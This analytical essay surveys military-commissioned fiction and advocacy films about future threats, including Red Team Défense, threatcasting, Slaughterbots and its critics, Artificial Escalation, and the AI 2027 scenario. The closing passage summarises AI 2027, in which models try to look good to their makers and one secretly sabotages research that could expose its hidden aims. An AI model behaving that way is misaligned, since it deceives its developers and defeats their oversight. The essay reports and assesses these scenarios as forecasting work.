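In *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting* (2025), the political scientist Eric Sangar objects to the story's ending. He reads it as showing that civilian institutions are powerless and the army is the last thing holding society together, which teaches readers to accept a larger political role for soldiers. Sangar makes the full argument in *How military forecasting projects can promote exceptionalist militarism* (2025), where "exceptionalist militarism" means that armed forces expand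 their influence by presenting themselves as the only ones able to meet an existential threat. He connects this with recent French disputes, including a 2021 open letter in which retired generals warned of "civilizational collapse".

The synopsis only partly supports Sangar. The army acts on the European Union's orders and stays at the authorities' request, so it does not seize power. But the authorities do almost nothing in the plot, which leaves out people who might have stopped the spheres in the 2030s, such as regulators and teachers. This may simply be because armies commission stories that give an army something to do, rather than because of a political project. An education ministry with the same premise would have asked for a story about schools. Whatever the reason, the story makes a mostly civilian threat look military, which could send money to the wrong ministry.

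### The public stories and the evidence of effect

The ministry released two stories from each season, including a trial "season 0".

| Season | Public story | Imagined threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (December 2020) | P-Nation | Climate refugees and people who refuse compulsory identity chips form a floating pirate nation |
| 0 | Barbary Pirates 3.0 | Hackers take over weapons that soldiers control through a brain interface |
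| 1 (July 2021) | Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold | Rival virtual realities obstruct an evacuation |
| 1 | The Sublime Porte Reopens | Hypervelocity missiles, and fortresses against them, lock a war in stalemate |
| 2 (2022) | After the Carbon Night | Strict energy limits hamper a jungle rescue |
| 2 | An Ecosystem War | Genetic engineering turns whole landscapes deadly |
| 3 (June 2023) | The Space Rush | Competition for resources on the Moon and asteroids turns into war |
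| 3 | Facing the Hydra | Implants turn a civilian population into an army |

None of the eight stories has an AI system as its main danger, although AI was one of the ministry's major themes in 2019. The classified stories may have covered it. The writers may also have been more useful on subjects with fewer specialists. Fayet and Férey credit the project with raising matters that planners sometimes neglect, such as the environment and cognitive warfare.

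Red Team Defense ended on 29 June 2023 with a ceremony at the Banque de France. Université PSL's *A Final Season for Red Team Defense* reports that more than 50 scientists and other experts took part, and lists the benefits as unconventional thinking, better anticipation and help in identifying new vulnerabilities. *Menaces du futur* (2023), a press release the Ministère des Armées issued the next day, also presented the work as preparation for future threats, but neither document identifies a plan that changed because of it.

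Chiva had called the project a limited experiment. He told the deputies that the agency would assess its effects after the third season, then decide whether to extend it, adjust it or perhaps recruit science-fiction writers into the ministry itself. By the time of the final ceremony he was head of arms procurement. No public assessment has followed, and the programme did not continue. Three months before the ceremony, Fayet and Férey still expected the ministry to renew the contract.

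The most concrete sign that the stories had an effect is Chiva's statement that in 2021 the agency was funding a study in response to a threat in a classified story. He did not name the subject or the cost, and the ministry has not published the result. The Ministère des Armées' *Immersion dans l'innovation navale de défense* describes a naval event in Toulon whose organisers borrowed the Red Team's futures to show spectators about 15 naval technologies in an imaginary 2035. People in the navy did use the stories, then, but as a setting for inventions that others had brought. Michaud adds that President Macron consults the stories to refine his view of the world, which shows at most that an important reader noticed them.

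Other claims are weaker. Chiva remarked that the Covid-19 pandemic resembled one of the team's scenarios, but the team presented its first work in December 2020, months after the pandemic began. When a deputy asked whether a pandemic had been among the scenarios, Chiva credited a different document, *Chocs futurs*, from the government's defence and security secretariat. Roussié and colleagues point to official work on climate and energy as a sign that "P-Nation" had picked an urgent subject. The minister had presented her energy strategy about three months before the story came out, so the ministry did not need the story to begin that work.

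Fayet and Férey's interviews are the best source on how the ministry received the stories. Its foresight staff widely agreed that the project had "opened the chakras" of the hierarchy and acted as "itching powder", but the stories had not spread throughout the ministry. Some planners found 2030–2060 too far away and saw no steps connecting the present to the world of the plot. Fayet and Férey also thought that leaving real adversaries unnamed in the published versions might make the ministry less likely to take up the stories. Michaud says the countries were invented to avoid diplomatic rows, so the decision to publish may have made the stories less useful to planners. Fayet and Férey also call the project a marketing tool, based on an interview at the agency that ran it.

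Roussie, Adam-Ledunois and Damart (2025), in *La science-fiction, levier de transformation organisationnelle*, note that researchers know little about how fiction commissioned by armed forces affects the institutions that commission it. They analysed what ministry staff said during the writing and identified "creative friction" between insiders and outsiders. Roussie had helped to run the project. The study examines the effect on participants, so it cannot show whether the fiction changed budgets.

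Apart from one unnamed study, there is no public evidence that Red Team Défense changed a French plan or budget. Given the secrecy, this is weak evidence that it changed nothing, and a €2 million programme could be worthwhile without changing much. The programme has ended, but on Bastille Day Atlantico's *Et si l’armée était le seul endroit où l’on est encore capable* (2026) still cited it as an example of how the army anticipates technological change.

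### Stories meant to prevent what they describe

Michaud calls the Red Team's stories "dysperformative" because the French army struggles or loses in them so that officers will act to prevent the events. Philosophers call a statement "performative" if saying it makes it so, as when someone makes a promise, and science fiction can work in a similar way when engineers build a gadget they have read about. According to Michaud, Roussie described the aim of the Red Team's stories as frightening military experts into finding solutions.

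As with the ban on blinding lasers, nobody can prove that the prevented events would have happened. But prevention requires action, so a ministry can at least point to the measure it took.

Michaud distinguishes between a story's setting, which the army wants to avoid, and its technology, which somebody may well build. Minvielle and Wathelet (2023), two members of the project, describe in *Quand l’armure ne fait pas le soldat* how close the technology could come to existing plans. For "After the Carbon Night" the designers created the Enskin, a suit that captures energy from the soldier's body. They drew on technology already in development and accepted a more conventional look than in earlier stories, because they wanted to convince officers that the energy problem was important.

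Michaud also lists ways that commissioning fiction could go wrong. A large number of imagined dangers could overwhelm the general staff, mislead it or waste its time. The public might take fright, or suspect the army of exaggerating dangers to increase its budget. A future dictator might read the stories and copy a plan. This last risk seems the least worrying, because Michaud says most of the inventions had already appeared in novels and films that anyone can buy. Overwhelming the staff is a more serious risk, given Bruce Schneier's warning about long lists of risks.

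### The writers who refused

Some writers and publishers opposed the project. The publisher La Volte, known for the novels of Alain Damasio, regretted the army's use of science fiction and argued that imagination would do more good in social and environmental work. Writers had protested in 2019, when the ministry presented the project at the Utopiales science-fiction festival, and the news site Mediapart later described the army as assaulting "our imaginations". Chiva recalled that many authors he first met were hostile to the army or thought it existed to put down revolts.

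Michaud finds La Volte's position humane but says it rests on a dislike of armies and capitalism, and that a state facing hostile neighbours needs a strong defence. Minvielle and Wathelet reply that critics talk as if writers owned the imagination, and that no subject is off limits to this kind of fiction. Their reply answers the complaint about ownership but not La Volte's point about what deserves a writer's effort.

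The refusals also matter to the quality of the work, because a red team is supposed to think of what the institution won't, and the writers who refused were the most likely to imagine the army as part of the threat. Those who joined could also come to think like the military they wrote for. Michaud quotes one as admitting "I speak their language now" in April 2022, after two years among officers.

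Critics have also asked who the published stories were for. *The Seers and the Guards* (2026), a conference paper that draws on 18 interviews, argues that fiction such as the French stories and a series of American military graphic novels from 2018 to 2023 helps Western armed forces agree on what counts as an "emerging" threat, and encourages parliamentarians and young people to adopt military priorities. Chiva acknowledged part of this when he told the deputies that the future captain of the 2030 aircraft carrier was still at school, and that the writers' contract allowed for films, books and comics. The first book became a bestseller, according to Sangar. If allied armies and their parliaments rank threats in the same way because they have read the same kind of story, their agreement is not evidence that the ranking is right.

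### Singer and Cole's sourced novels

In *La fabrique des récits de science-fiction à visée prospective*, Adam-Ledunois and Damart (2024) checked 38 stories written for defence bodies against seven features that a literary scholar considers typical of science fiction, and found great variety. The French writers invented countries and set their stories between 2030 and 2060. P. W. Singer and August Cole, who wrote *Ghost Fleet*, use real countries and stay closer to the present.

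Singer had written about military robots, and Cole had covered the defence industry as a journalist. They required every technology in *Ghost Fleet* to exist already or be in development, and the novel has several hundred endnotes. An officer who doubts that a weapon is real can look up the source, which avoids the argument over plausibility that worried the French. A reader can confirm from the notes that a type of drone exists, but not that China would start this war or that the drone would decide it.

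Commercial publishers sold Singer and Cole's novel *Ghost Fleet* to the public. Their company, Useful Fiction, uses the same method for military clients. A client brings a problem, the writers research it and put the findings into a short story with sources, and the client circulates the story among its staff. Singer and Cole also teach the technique to soldiers, as at a workshop in Tampa, Florida, in 2022. Officials noticed the novel, and the Pentagon later had a programme of crewless ships called Ghost Fleet Overlord. Even if the name came from the book, that would not show that the idea for the ships did.

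Singer and Cole also wrote for the British defence ministry, whose Defence Science and Technology Laboratory published *Stories from Tomorrow* in 2023. This free collection of eight short stories covers technologies such as AI, drone swarms, quantum computing and human enhancement, and was meant to help people in defence think about how new science might change their work. It started from a list of technologies, whereas the French started from enemies and situations. Writers who start from a technology will nearly always find an important use for it, so the eight stories cannot show the ministry which technology deserves the most money. There is no public evidence that any British programme changed because of the collection.

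### Threatcasting in the US Army

In threatcasting, the participants write the stories themselves. Brian David Johnson, a futurist who had worked at Intel, developed the method, and the Army Cyber Institute at West Point adopted it in partnership with Arizona State University. Soldiers, officials, academics and business people listen to short talks by specialists and note the points that seem important. Small groups then use a few of those points to invent a person about ten years in the future, and write a short story about where this person lives and what happens to them when a threat arrives.

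The groups then work backwards. They list "gates", which are actions that defenders could take to prevent or weaken the threat, and "flags", which are events outside the defenders' control that would show the threat getting closer. They also set out what should happen over the next few years. Afterwards the organisers look for patterns across all the stories and write a report.

In threatcasting, the storytellers must identify flags, or warning signs of the threat they have imagined, before the workshop ends. This comes close to the old method for avoiding surprise that the 9/11 Commission found nobody had applied to hijacked aircraft, where a flag would have been suspicious people taking flying lessons. Red Team Défense left such work to a separate team and kept the results secret. Somebody still has to watch for the flags after a threatcasting workshop, and the workshop cannot give orders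 to the people who would do so. Patterns across groups also need to be read with some caution. If six groups out of ten write about poisoned data, they may all have heard the same talk about it that morning.

The institute also published comics. *Invisible Force*, a study of the Army comic of that name, describes how the comic mixes fiction with expert comment on AI and the manipulation of social media in future wars. The comic was meant to help decision-makers think ahead, explain strategy to soldiers and alert the public. The study calls this military propaganda, while *The Seers and the Guards* argues that scholars should take such work seriously as a form of security expertise. The mixture of audiences matters more than the label, because a comic that has to hold the public's attention will favour dangers that make striking pictures.

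### Germany's Project Cassandra

The German defence ministry funded a project that searched existing novels for early signs of conflict and commissioned no new fiction. Jürgen Wertheimer, a literary scholar at the University of Tübingen, proposed the approach. In Worldcrunch's *Why The World’s Military Leaders Are Drafting Science Fiction Writers*, Wertheimer says that some authors are extremely sensitive to "changes and mood swings in society" and put them into words. The same article reports that Germany already used a computer system to predict conflicts, but that it could not detect implied meaning or social cues. Wertheimer's team was supposed to find what the system missed.

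The researchers collected novels from a region and recorded how they were received, including prizes, bans and public attacks on the author. They scored the books on these points, and the scores were meant to show where hostility was rising. *Stone Dreams*, a novel by the Azerbaijani writer Akram Aylisli that showed sympathy for Armenians, is the kind of case they looked for. In 2013 the president of Azerbaijan stripped Aylisli of an honorary title and a pension, and crowds burned his books. Azerbaijan and Armenia fought a war in 2020.

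Much of this evidence comes from real events. The plot of *Stone Dreams* proves nothing about the future, but the burning gave outsiders evidence of a public mood that troop counts would have missed. The method therefore avoids treating an invented story as data. Its weakness is that it might produce many false alarms, because governments ban books and crowds denounce authors in many places where no war follows. Azerbaijan and Armenia had also fought over the same territory in the 1990s, so a forecaster could have known without the novel that they might fight again. The ministry's funding ended in 2020, before the project had a long enough record of forecasts to show whether novels added anything to the usual warning signs.

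## The film Slaughterbots: its argument and its critics

Armed forces commission fiction because they are unsure which threats to prepare for. The Future of Life Institute had already decided which threat to warn about and what remedy to propose when it funded *Slaughterbots*, a film of just under eight minutes released in November 2017.

The idea for *Slaughterbots* came from Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, who thought that opponents of autonomous weapons were failing to explain the danger to officials. As an example, he told Crowder (2017) in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a very senior Pentagon official had said to him "with a straight face" that experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films. Russell was instead worried that a small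 group could launch as many of these weapons as it could afford. He wrote a one-page outline for the film, but little of it survived after a production company worked on the script.

### What happens in the film

In *Slaughterbots*, the chief executive of StratoEnergetics, a fictional arms company, presents a palm-sized drone to an audience as if launching a new phone. The drone has a camera, face-recognition software and a small shaped charge, an explosive moulded to direct its force one way. It dodges, finds a mannequin and blows open its skull. The executive then describes swarms that can get inside buildings and claims that $25 million buys enough drones to kill half a city. The Drive's *Slaughterbots Short Film Warns of the Dangers of Weaponized Drones* quotes his pitch, "Take out your enemy, virtually risk-free."

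The story then moves to news reports. Someone has got hold of the drones, and the film only briefly explains how. A swarm breaks into the US Senate and kills senators from one party only. Other drones kill student activists. Armed police patrol empty streets, and nobody can establish who sent the weapons or why.

In the last forty seconds, Russell speaks to the camera as himself. He says the film "shows the results of integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have", and that letting machines choose to kill people will devastate security and freedom. Common Dreams (2017) reported his closing warning that "the window to act is closing fast". The drones were computer graphics, including the one in the executive's hand.

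Russell presented the film in Geneva during the first meeting of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which more than 70 countries attended. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hosted the event (Cussins 2017, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*). This was a change of tactics for the Campaign, which had kept science fiction away from the diplomats in its early years. The film's makers wanted governments to agree to a legally binding ban. Russell told Crowder that he thought such a ban was less likely than not within a decade, and that he could imagine a partial ban on weapons aimed at people that still allowed autonomy in submarine warfare or aerial combat.

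Paul Scharre, the film's best-known critic, wrote in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) that it had more than 2 million views by 22 December. The Institute's own figures are far higher. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Davey, 2018) reported about 60 million views by the end of April 2018, and the Institute was claiming more than 70 million by late 2021. It did not explain how it counted, though the larger totals presumably include copies on other sites. Andrew Yang, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, linked to the film in 2020 when he called for a global ban, as Slashdot's *Andrew Yang Warns Against 'Slaughterbots' and Urges Global Ban on Autonomous Weaponry* noted. The film was widely noticed, but that does not show that it influenced any delegation in Geneva.

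### Why killing would scale with money

Russell argues that when a person has to steer each weapon, the size of an attack depends on how many trained people the attacker has, but if software does the steering, the attacker needs only more hardware. Once machines can decide to kill, he told Crowder, "you can have as much death as you want." He compared this ability to scale with that of Google, which answers a billion customers without a billion employees because its program repeats the same loop for each of them. His argument would hold for a much clumsier drone than the one in the film.

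Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who also ran a small drone company, worked out a rough design for such drones in *'Slaughterbots' and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems* (2017). He thought that with $10 million for development he could make them for about $200 each, with a computer the size of a sugar cube. At that price, the executive's $25 million would buy 125,000 drones, not counting development costs.

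Suppose an attacker has a budget *B*, each drone costs *c*, and training, equipping and paying one operator costs *w*. If each operator can carry out *k* attacks, the attacker can afford *B* ÷ (*c* + *w*/*k*) attacks. Autonomy removes the *w*/*k* term. The results below assume $200 a drone and a purely hypothetical $10,000 per operator.

| Who steers the drones | Cost per attack | Attacks for $25 million |
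|---|---|---|
| One operator per drone, all launched at once | $10,200 | About 2,450 |
| One operator for 100 drones, one after another | $300 | About 83,000 |
| Software | $200 | 125,000 |

Autonomy makes a single simultaneous attack about fifty times larger, but it increases the number of attacks by only half in a long campaign where operators can fly one drone after another. So the argument applies best to a surprise attack on a large population before anyone can take shelter. Russell conceded to Crowder that anyone launching a few dozen drones might as well pilot them, and that autonomy becomes necessary only at tens of thousands.

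Russell thought 50% reliability would be enough for the drones. At that rate 125,000 drones would kill 62,500 people, half of a city of 125,000, so the executive's boast is true of a small city. If defences stopped nine drones in ten, about 6,250 people would still die, roughly twice as many as on 11 September 2001. But if each drone cost $2,000, the same money would buy a tenth as many, and with the same defences they would kill 625 people. That would still be a massacre, but other weapons have killed as many. The calculation also leaves out the cost of moving the drones to the city and finding the victims, and $200 is what Weaver expected to pay to make a drone, not what an arms company would charge.

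The claim that a tiny charge can kill is better supported. In April 2018 a Swiss government drone centre tested a three-gram shaped charge on a model head and concluded that the chances of survival would be very small.

The film's makers call such drones potential weapons of mass destruction, a term governments usually reserve for nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They have two reasons besides the death toll. The first is that cheap weapons spread. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell pointed to the 75 million Kalashnikov rifles in private hands and called it naive to expect mass-produced swarms to stay with well-disciplined armies. The second is that attackers can use a swarm to kill selectively. Drones could kill one ethnic group, or one party in a legislature, and leave the buildings standing,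 whereas a nuclear bomb kills everyone nearby and ruins the city.

### The exchange in *IEEE Spectrum*

Scharre wrote in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that the film worked very well as propaganda but failed "miserably" as an argument for a ban. A former US Army Ranger, he had led the Pentagon group that drafted its policy on autonomy in weapons, and in 2017 he worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

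He didn't dispute that someone could build the drone, only four assumptions about what would happen next, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* quotes in full. The plot assumes that governments would mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence would exist, that governments couldn't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large, coordinated attacks. He said these assumptions ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

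He was most scornful about the film's omission of defences. The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and net small drones, he wrote, and chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Larger drones in the film blast holes in walls to let the small ones in, which he thought called for more than one layer of defence. He also thought a treaty would not address the danger, because terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons whatever governments signed, just as they drive ordinary cars into crowds. And because the film's drones pick out their victims precisely, he doubted that a ban would cover them.

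Chicken wire protects a window but not someone walking to work. Weaver, who feared that such weapons were inevitable, had described the difficulty of defending against them a month earlier. Autonomous drones have no radio link to an operator that defenders could jam. A city can't fire lasers or bullets over its own streets, and it can't spend a million dollars on every site it wants to protect. Weaver concluded that the US government should fund many small research projects on cheap, safe defences for civilians, not that states should ban the weapons. The dispute over defences is partly about engineering and partly about whether anyone will pay for them before an attack.

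Russell replied on 23 January 2018 with three colleagues from the Institute, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces long extracts from the reply, which began with mass production. The Switchblade, an American drone designed to kill people, with a wingspan of 0.6 metres, was already coming off production lines, and the maker of its warhead called it "fully scalable". It still needed a radio link, but the Pentagon had a programme to let drones hunt in packs with little or no contact. In 2016 the US Air Force had released 103 small Perdix drones from three fighter aircraft, and the drones coordinated their own movements.

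The Switchblade is good evidence that governments will buy small anti-personnel drones in quantity, and both sides in Ukraine have since built small attack drones by the million. Perdix is weaker evidence because the drones carried no weapons, and Russell and his colleagues could only say that it was hard to see why anyone would want 103 of them in close formation just for reconnaissance. Neither example shows a government planning a massacre, which was part of the assumption Scharre attacked. Russell and his colleagues replied that a government's intentions matter less than its stocks of drones, since whoever obtains a drone built to kill soldiers can aim it at civilians.

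They cited the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941, to show how hard defence can be. No government ever had a stronger motive to find countermeasures, they argued, yet after 40,000 bomber sorties the defences were at most 1.5% effective, worse than nine months earlier. The comparison supports a narrower claim than they needed, because defences did catch up with the threat, though three years later and after tens of thousands of deaths. By the late summer of 1944, British gunners with radar and a new kind of fuse were destroying most of the V-1 flying bombs, which, like the film's drones, had no pilots.

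They answered the two assumptions about terrorists together, arguing that mass-produced micro-drones would probably cost less than AK-47s, and would cost less to use because nobody has to train, house, feed or transport a gunman. They put the 2015 budget of Islamic State (ISIS) at about $2 billion, enough to buy millions of drones if the black market had them. States can already attack on a large scale with tanks and soldiers, while groups like ISIS can do so only with autonomous weapons, so an arms race would shift power towards groups that treaties do not restrain.

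This is the most interesting part of the reply because it changes the fourth assumption. Scharre asked whether a terrorist group could organise thousands of people or machines. If software does the organising, the group needs only to buy the drones and press a button. This requires software that can do the job and someone selling it ready-made. Whether the drones would reach the black market depends on institutions, and Russell and his colleagues assumed an answer to that question. Even with a budget of $2 billion, a group could not buy the drones if manufacturers checked their customers and armies guarded their stores.

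In February 2018 Scharre closed the exchange with *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018). He said that he and his critics agreed on what was technically feasible but disagreed about what the technology would lead to, a question that depended as much on sociology, politics and human institutions as on engineering. He also moved some way towards their view. He pointed to two attacks from the previous few weeks, one by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and one by three remote-controlled boats on a Saudi-flagged tanker in the Red Sea. He predicted more such attacks, larger and more autonomous, and eventually swarms, but he still did not think that non-state groups would carry out attacks on the scale of mass destruction.

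### What remained in dispute

Two years later Scharre conceded a different danger. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), he called it "a very, very valid" concern that a dictator might use autonomous weapons against the population. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, as some did when the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, and machines would remove that check. In this scenario the government that bought the weapons uses them, so no theft or terrorist group capable of difficult logistics is needed. It avoids most of the assumptions Scharre had attacked, and the Institute might have had a stronger film if the buyer at the product launch had been the villain.

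Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone swarms and terrorism, took a middle position on the 2021 podcast with Russell. He thought nonstate groups could acquire many quadcopters and coordinate them, but that swarms combining large ground vehicles, boats and aircraft would remain limited to states. As an example of how badly terrorists handle advanced weapons, he cited Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. He estimated that the cult had about a billion dollars. It tried to make botulinum toxin, which kills in minute doses, but a member who fell into a vat of what the cult believed was the toxin climbed out unharmed.

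Russell replied that no companies sell biological weapons, while several already advertised autonomous ones. A future group might therefore be able to buy its weapon, whereas Aum had to invent its own. He knew of demonstrations with up to about 250 drones flying fairly simple formations, but of nothing like a swarm of 10,000 fighting as a unit. He still thought, as he had in 2017, that a crash programme could produce such a swarm in less than two years. By July 2026, Choussat (2026) was arguing that most of the technology existed, with fist-sized airframes and human-tracking software already at the front.

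The two sides also disagreed about what a treaty could do. Russell's model is the Chemical Weapons Convention. Recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, but nobody mass-produces the weapons, partly because chemical companies must check who is ordering large amounts of the ingredients. Tegmark similarly credited the ban on biological weapons with creating a stigma so strong that bioterrorism hardly happens, even though states have cheated. Kallenborn pointed out that armies gave up gas and germs partly because they could not control them. Wind might blow gas back on the soldiers who released it, for example. Weapons that find their own targets appeal to generals because they offer more control. Scharre, who was not arguing for a ban, suggested landmines as a closer precedent on the 2020 podcast. Armies could in principle have used landmines responsibly by marking and recording their minefields,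 but many scattered them from the air, and campaigners won a ban because armies could not be trusted with a weapon they found useful.

A treaty of that kind would reduce the number of drones in the world's arsenals, and so the number anyone could steal, but it would do little about a few dozen homemade ones. Russell and Scharre more or less agree on both points. They disagree about whether the large attack is likely enough to shape policy. No one in the exchange estimates its probability, and the film could not have provided an estimate.

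In *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, a paper on Russell's 2021 BBC lectures on AI, Keith Scott of De Montfort University called the vision of *Slaughterbots* deliberately extreme. He complained that listeners to the lecture on war would think autonomous weapons were the only issue in military AI. He expected Western forces to use AI first for supplies, maintenance and sorting information for commanders. His complaint is fair about a lecture billed as covering AI in warfare, but weaker against a campaign film, which isn't expected to survey the field. The most likely use of a technology also need not be the one that most needs a law, and Scott himself accepted that terrorists might use autonomous weapons.

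### The sequel and a narrower demand

The Institute released *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()* on 30 November 2021, shortly before the CCW's review conference. The film shows autonomous weapons as the usual choice of armies and of anyone else who wants to attack a particular group or person. According to the campaign's website, *The urgent fight to stop Slaughterbots*, the first film warned of what was coming and the second shows that the weapons "have arrived".

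The press release, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021), also answered critics who had called the first film unrealistic and technically unfeasible, saying that "slaughterbots have been used on the battlefield" since then. Scott mentions one case, a Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya. That case answers the claim that the weapons were impossible, but Scharre had not made that claim. A few football-sized drones in a civil war do not show that terrorists can get thousands of them or that cities can't defend themselves.

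The sequel changed the original film's demand more than its warning. In 2017 Russell asked the audience to act and left the terms of a ban to others. The sequel ends with what Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, calls "a concrete path". It takes this from the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. The Institute directed viewers to an Amnesty International petition and held a panel discussion with the Red Cross and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The website now calls for a treaty that bans the most unpredictable and dangerous weapons and regulates the rest.

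On the podcast nine months earlier, Russell had suggested a ban that he thought the large military powers might accept. It would cover only weapons with payloads below perhaps 5 or 20 kilograms, leaving the powers their autonomous tanks and submarines. He cited the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned explosive projectiles under 400 grams. Armies could keep shells for destroying buildings but could not use exploding bullets against people. A payload limit follows from the scalability argument, since the ban would cover the weapons an attacker can buy by the hundred thousand.

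### *Artificial Escalation*

In July 2023 the Institute released *Artificial Escalation*, a short film set in 2032, when the United States and China have both put AI into the systems that warn of nuclear attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Tegmark told TIME that the Institute wanted to show AI speeding up a crisis until people could no longer assess it or signal their intentions. StratoEnergetics returns as the company that sells the American system, but this film has no terrorists, and nobody in it intends a massacre.

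The Future of Life Institute also published a minute-by-minute backstory. A Chinese drone malfunctions during an exercise and strays over Taiwan, which shoots it down. China responds with an experimental AI cyberweapon, which spreads further than its operators expected and gets into the American nuclear command network. The American AI recommends a higher alert. The Chinese AI classifies the change in American missile defences as preparation for a first strike. A Chinese underwater drone, told to follow an American submarine more closely, destroys itself to avoid capture and sinks the submarine. Taiwan fires 34 conventional cruise missiles, which China thinks may be nuclear. China launches 93 minutes after the first drone went off course, and nearly eight billion people starve in the years that follow.

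Humans approve the most important steps. Operators accept the AI's recommendation to go to a high state of alert "with surprisingly little pushback", and the US president authorises a cyberattack on Chinese missiles. *Artificial Escalation* (2023), an article accompanying the film in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that people usually picture losing control of AI to a rogue machine or a malicious user, but that a more realistic danger is people willingly handing over control while believing they still have it. The article compares this danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another briefly wiped enormous sums off the American stock market. It appeared the day before the UN Security Council met to discuss AI.

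The backstory's references, set in grey boxes, support the technology, such as the Pentagon's planned network linking all the services, but not the plot. The same is true of the endnotes to *Ghost Fleet*. Besides AI, the plot depends on China keeping its missiles ready to launch at short notice, on the United States giving Taiwan missiles that could carry nuclear warheads while refusing inspections, and on neither side having a channel the other trusts. The backstory describes the first two as unwise. Governments could reverse both, and set up a hotline, without settling anything about AI. The war in the film is therefore very improbable, but a government can still use it to find weak points. In this respect the film is closer to UNIDIR's invented battlefields than to *Slaughterbots*.

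AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that AI does not and will not have the role that films and studies of this kind give it, because using nuclear weapons is always ultimately a political decision. The objection is strongest against stories in which a machine launches the missiles, but in *Artificial Escalation* politicians and officers make the decisions, based on the output of machines.

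The request this time was more specific, asking governments to prohibit certain uses of AI in nuclear command and keep people in control. In late 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that AI should not make the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposed extending the agreement to every nuclear-armed state. No public evidence connects the agreement to the film. Both governments in the film could have kept to it and still gone to war, because the machines did their damage before any launch decision, through the alerts, the automatic cyberdefences and the underwater drone.

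## AI 2027 and other written scenarios of advanced AI

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published online in April 2025, is meant as a prediction, unlike the war in the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Escalation*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his four co-authors gave their goal as "predictive accuracy", put dates and numbers on most of the steps in the story, and planned to pay prizes for the best rival scenarios.

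*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario because its writers found claims about the future "often frustratingly vague". A warning that AI will be dangerous if countries race to build it is hard to prove wrong, and someone can make it without working out who does what first. A writer who has to describe what a company does from one month to the next finds out which steps are missing. Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, described the tradeoff in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026): a vague statement is more likely to be true, but a specific hypothesis is valuable even when it is improbable.

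Dates also let other people check a scenario's predictions. In a shorter scenario written in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo foresaw export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason step by step before answering. He and his co-authors admit that it also got many things wrong.

### How the authors built it

The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then discarded the draft and repeated the process. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which each player takes the role of a company or government and pursues its interests, and more than 100 people commented on the text. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, then rewrote it, and the others credit him with the entertaining parts.

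For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For 2027, it relies on measurements of the longest coding tasks that models can complete, made by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it. That length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the doublings kept getting faster, by March 2027 models would be able to complete tasks that take a person years, with an 80% success rate. AI 2027 calls such a model a "superhuman coder", meaning it can do any coding job that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, faster and more cheaply.

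AI 2027 calls its forecast to the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest, and says the changes it places in 2027 could happen about five times faster or slower, in a few months or in five years. A footnote adds that the forecasters' median dates were later than the story's dates, which Kokotajlo and Lifland describe as "something like our mode". The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. If 2027 had a 20% chance and every other year had less, 2027 would be the mode, but there would still be an 80% chance that the event would not happen that year.

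### The plot

AI 2027 describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds the largest datacentres in the world and uses each of its models to speed up research on the next.

| Date in the story | Model | Speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research compared with humans working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times |
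| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times |

*AI 2027* assumes that half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, which grows at its usual rate. Making algorithmic progress ten times faster therefore makes overall progress 5.5 times faster (½ × 10 + ½ × 1).

In AI 2027, China's government merges its AI companies' research in mid-2026, and its spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in February 2027. The Pentagon has just learned how well Agent-2 can hack, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's priority list. Washington retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

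Meanwhile OpenBrain trains its models to follow a written set of rules but cannot check whether the training worked. Agent-3 tries to look good to its makers. Agent-4 has its own aims and secretly sabotages research that might expose it. Staff find several clues to this but no proof. In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the staff's memo to the *New York Times*. The government then sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with the Chinese company DeepCent two months behind OpenBrain.

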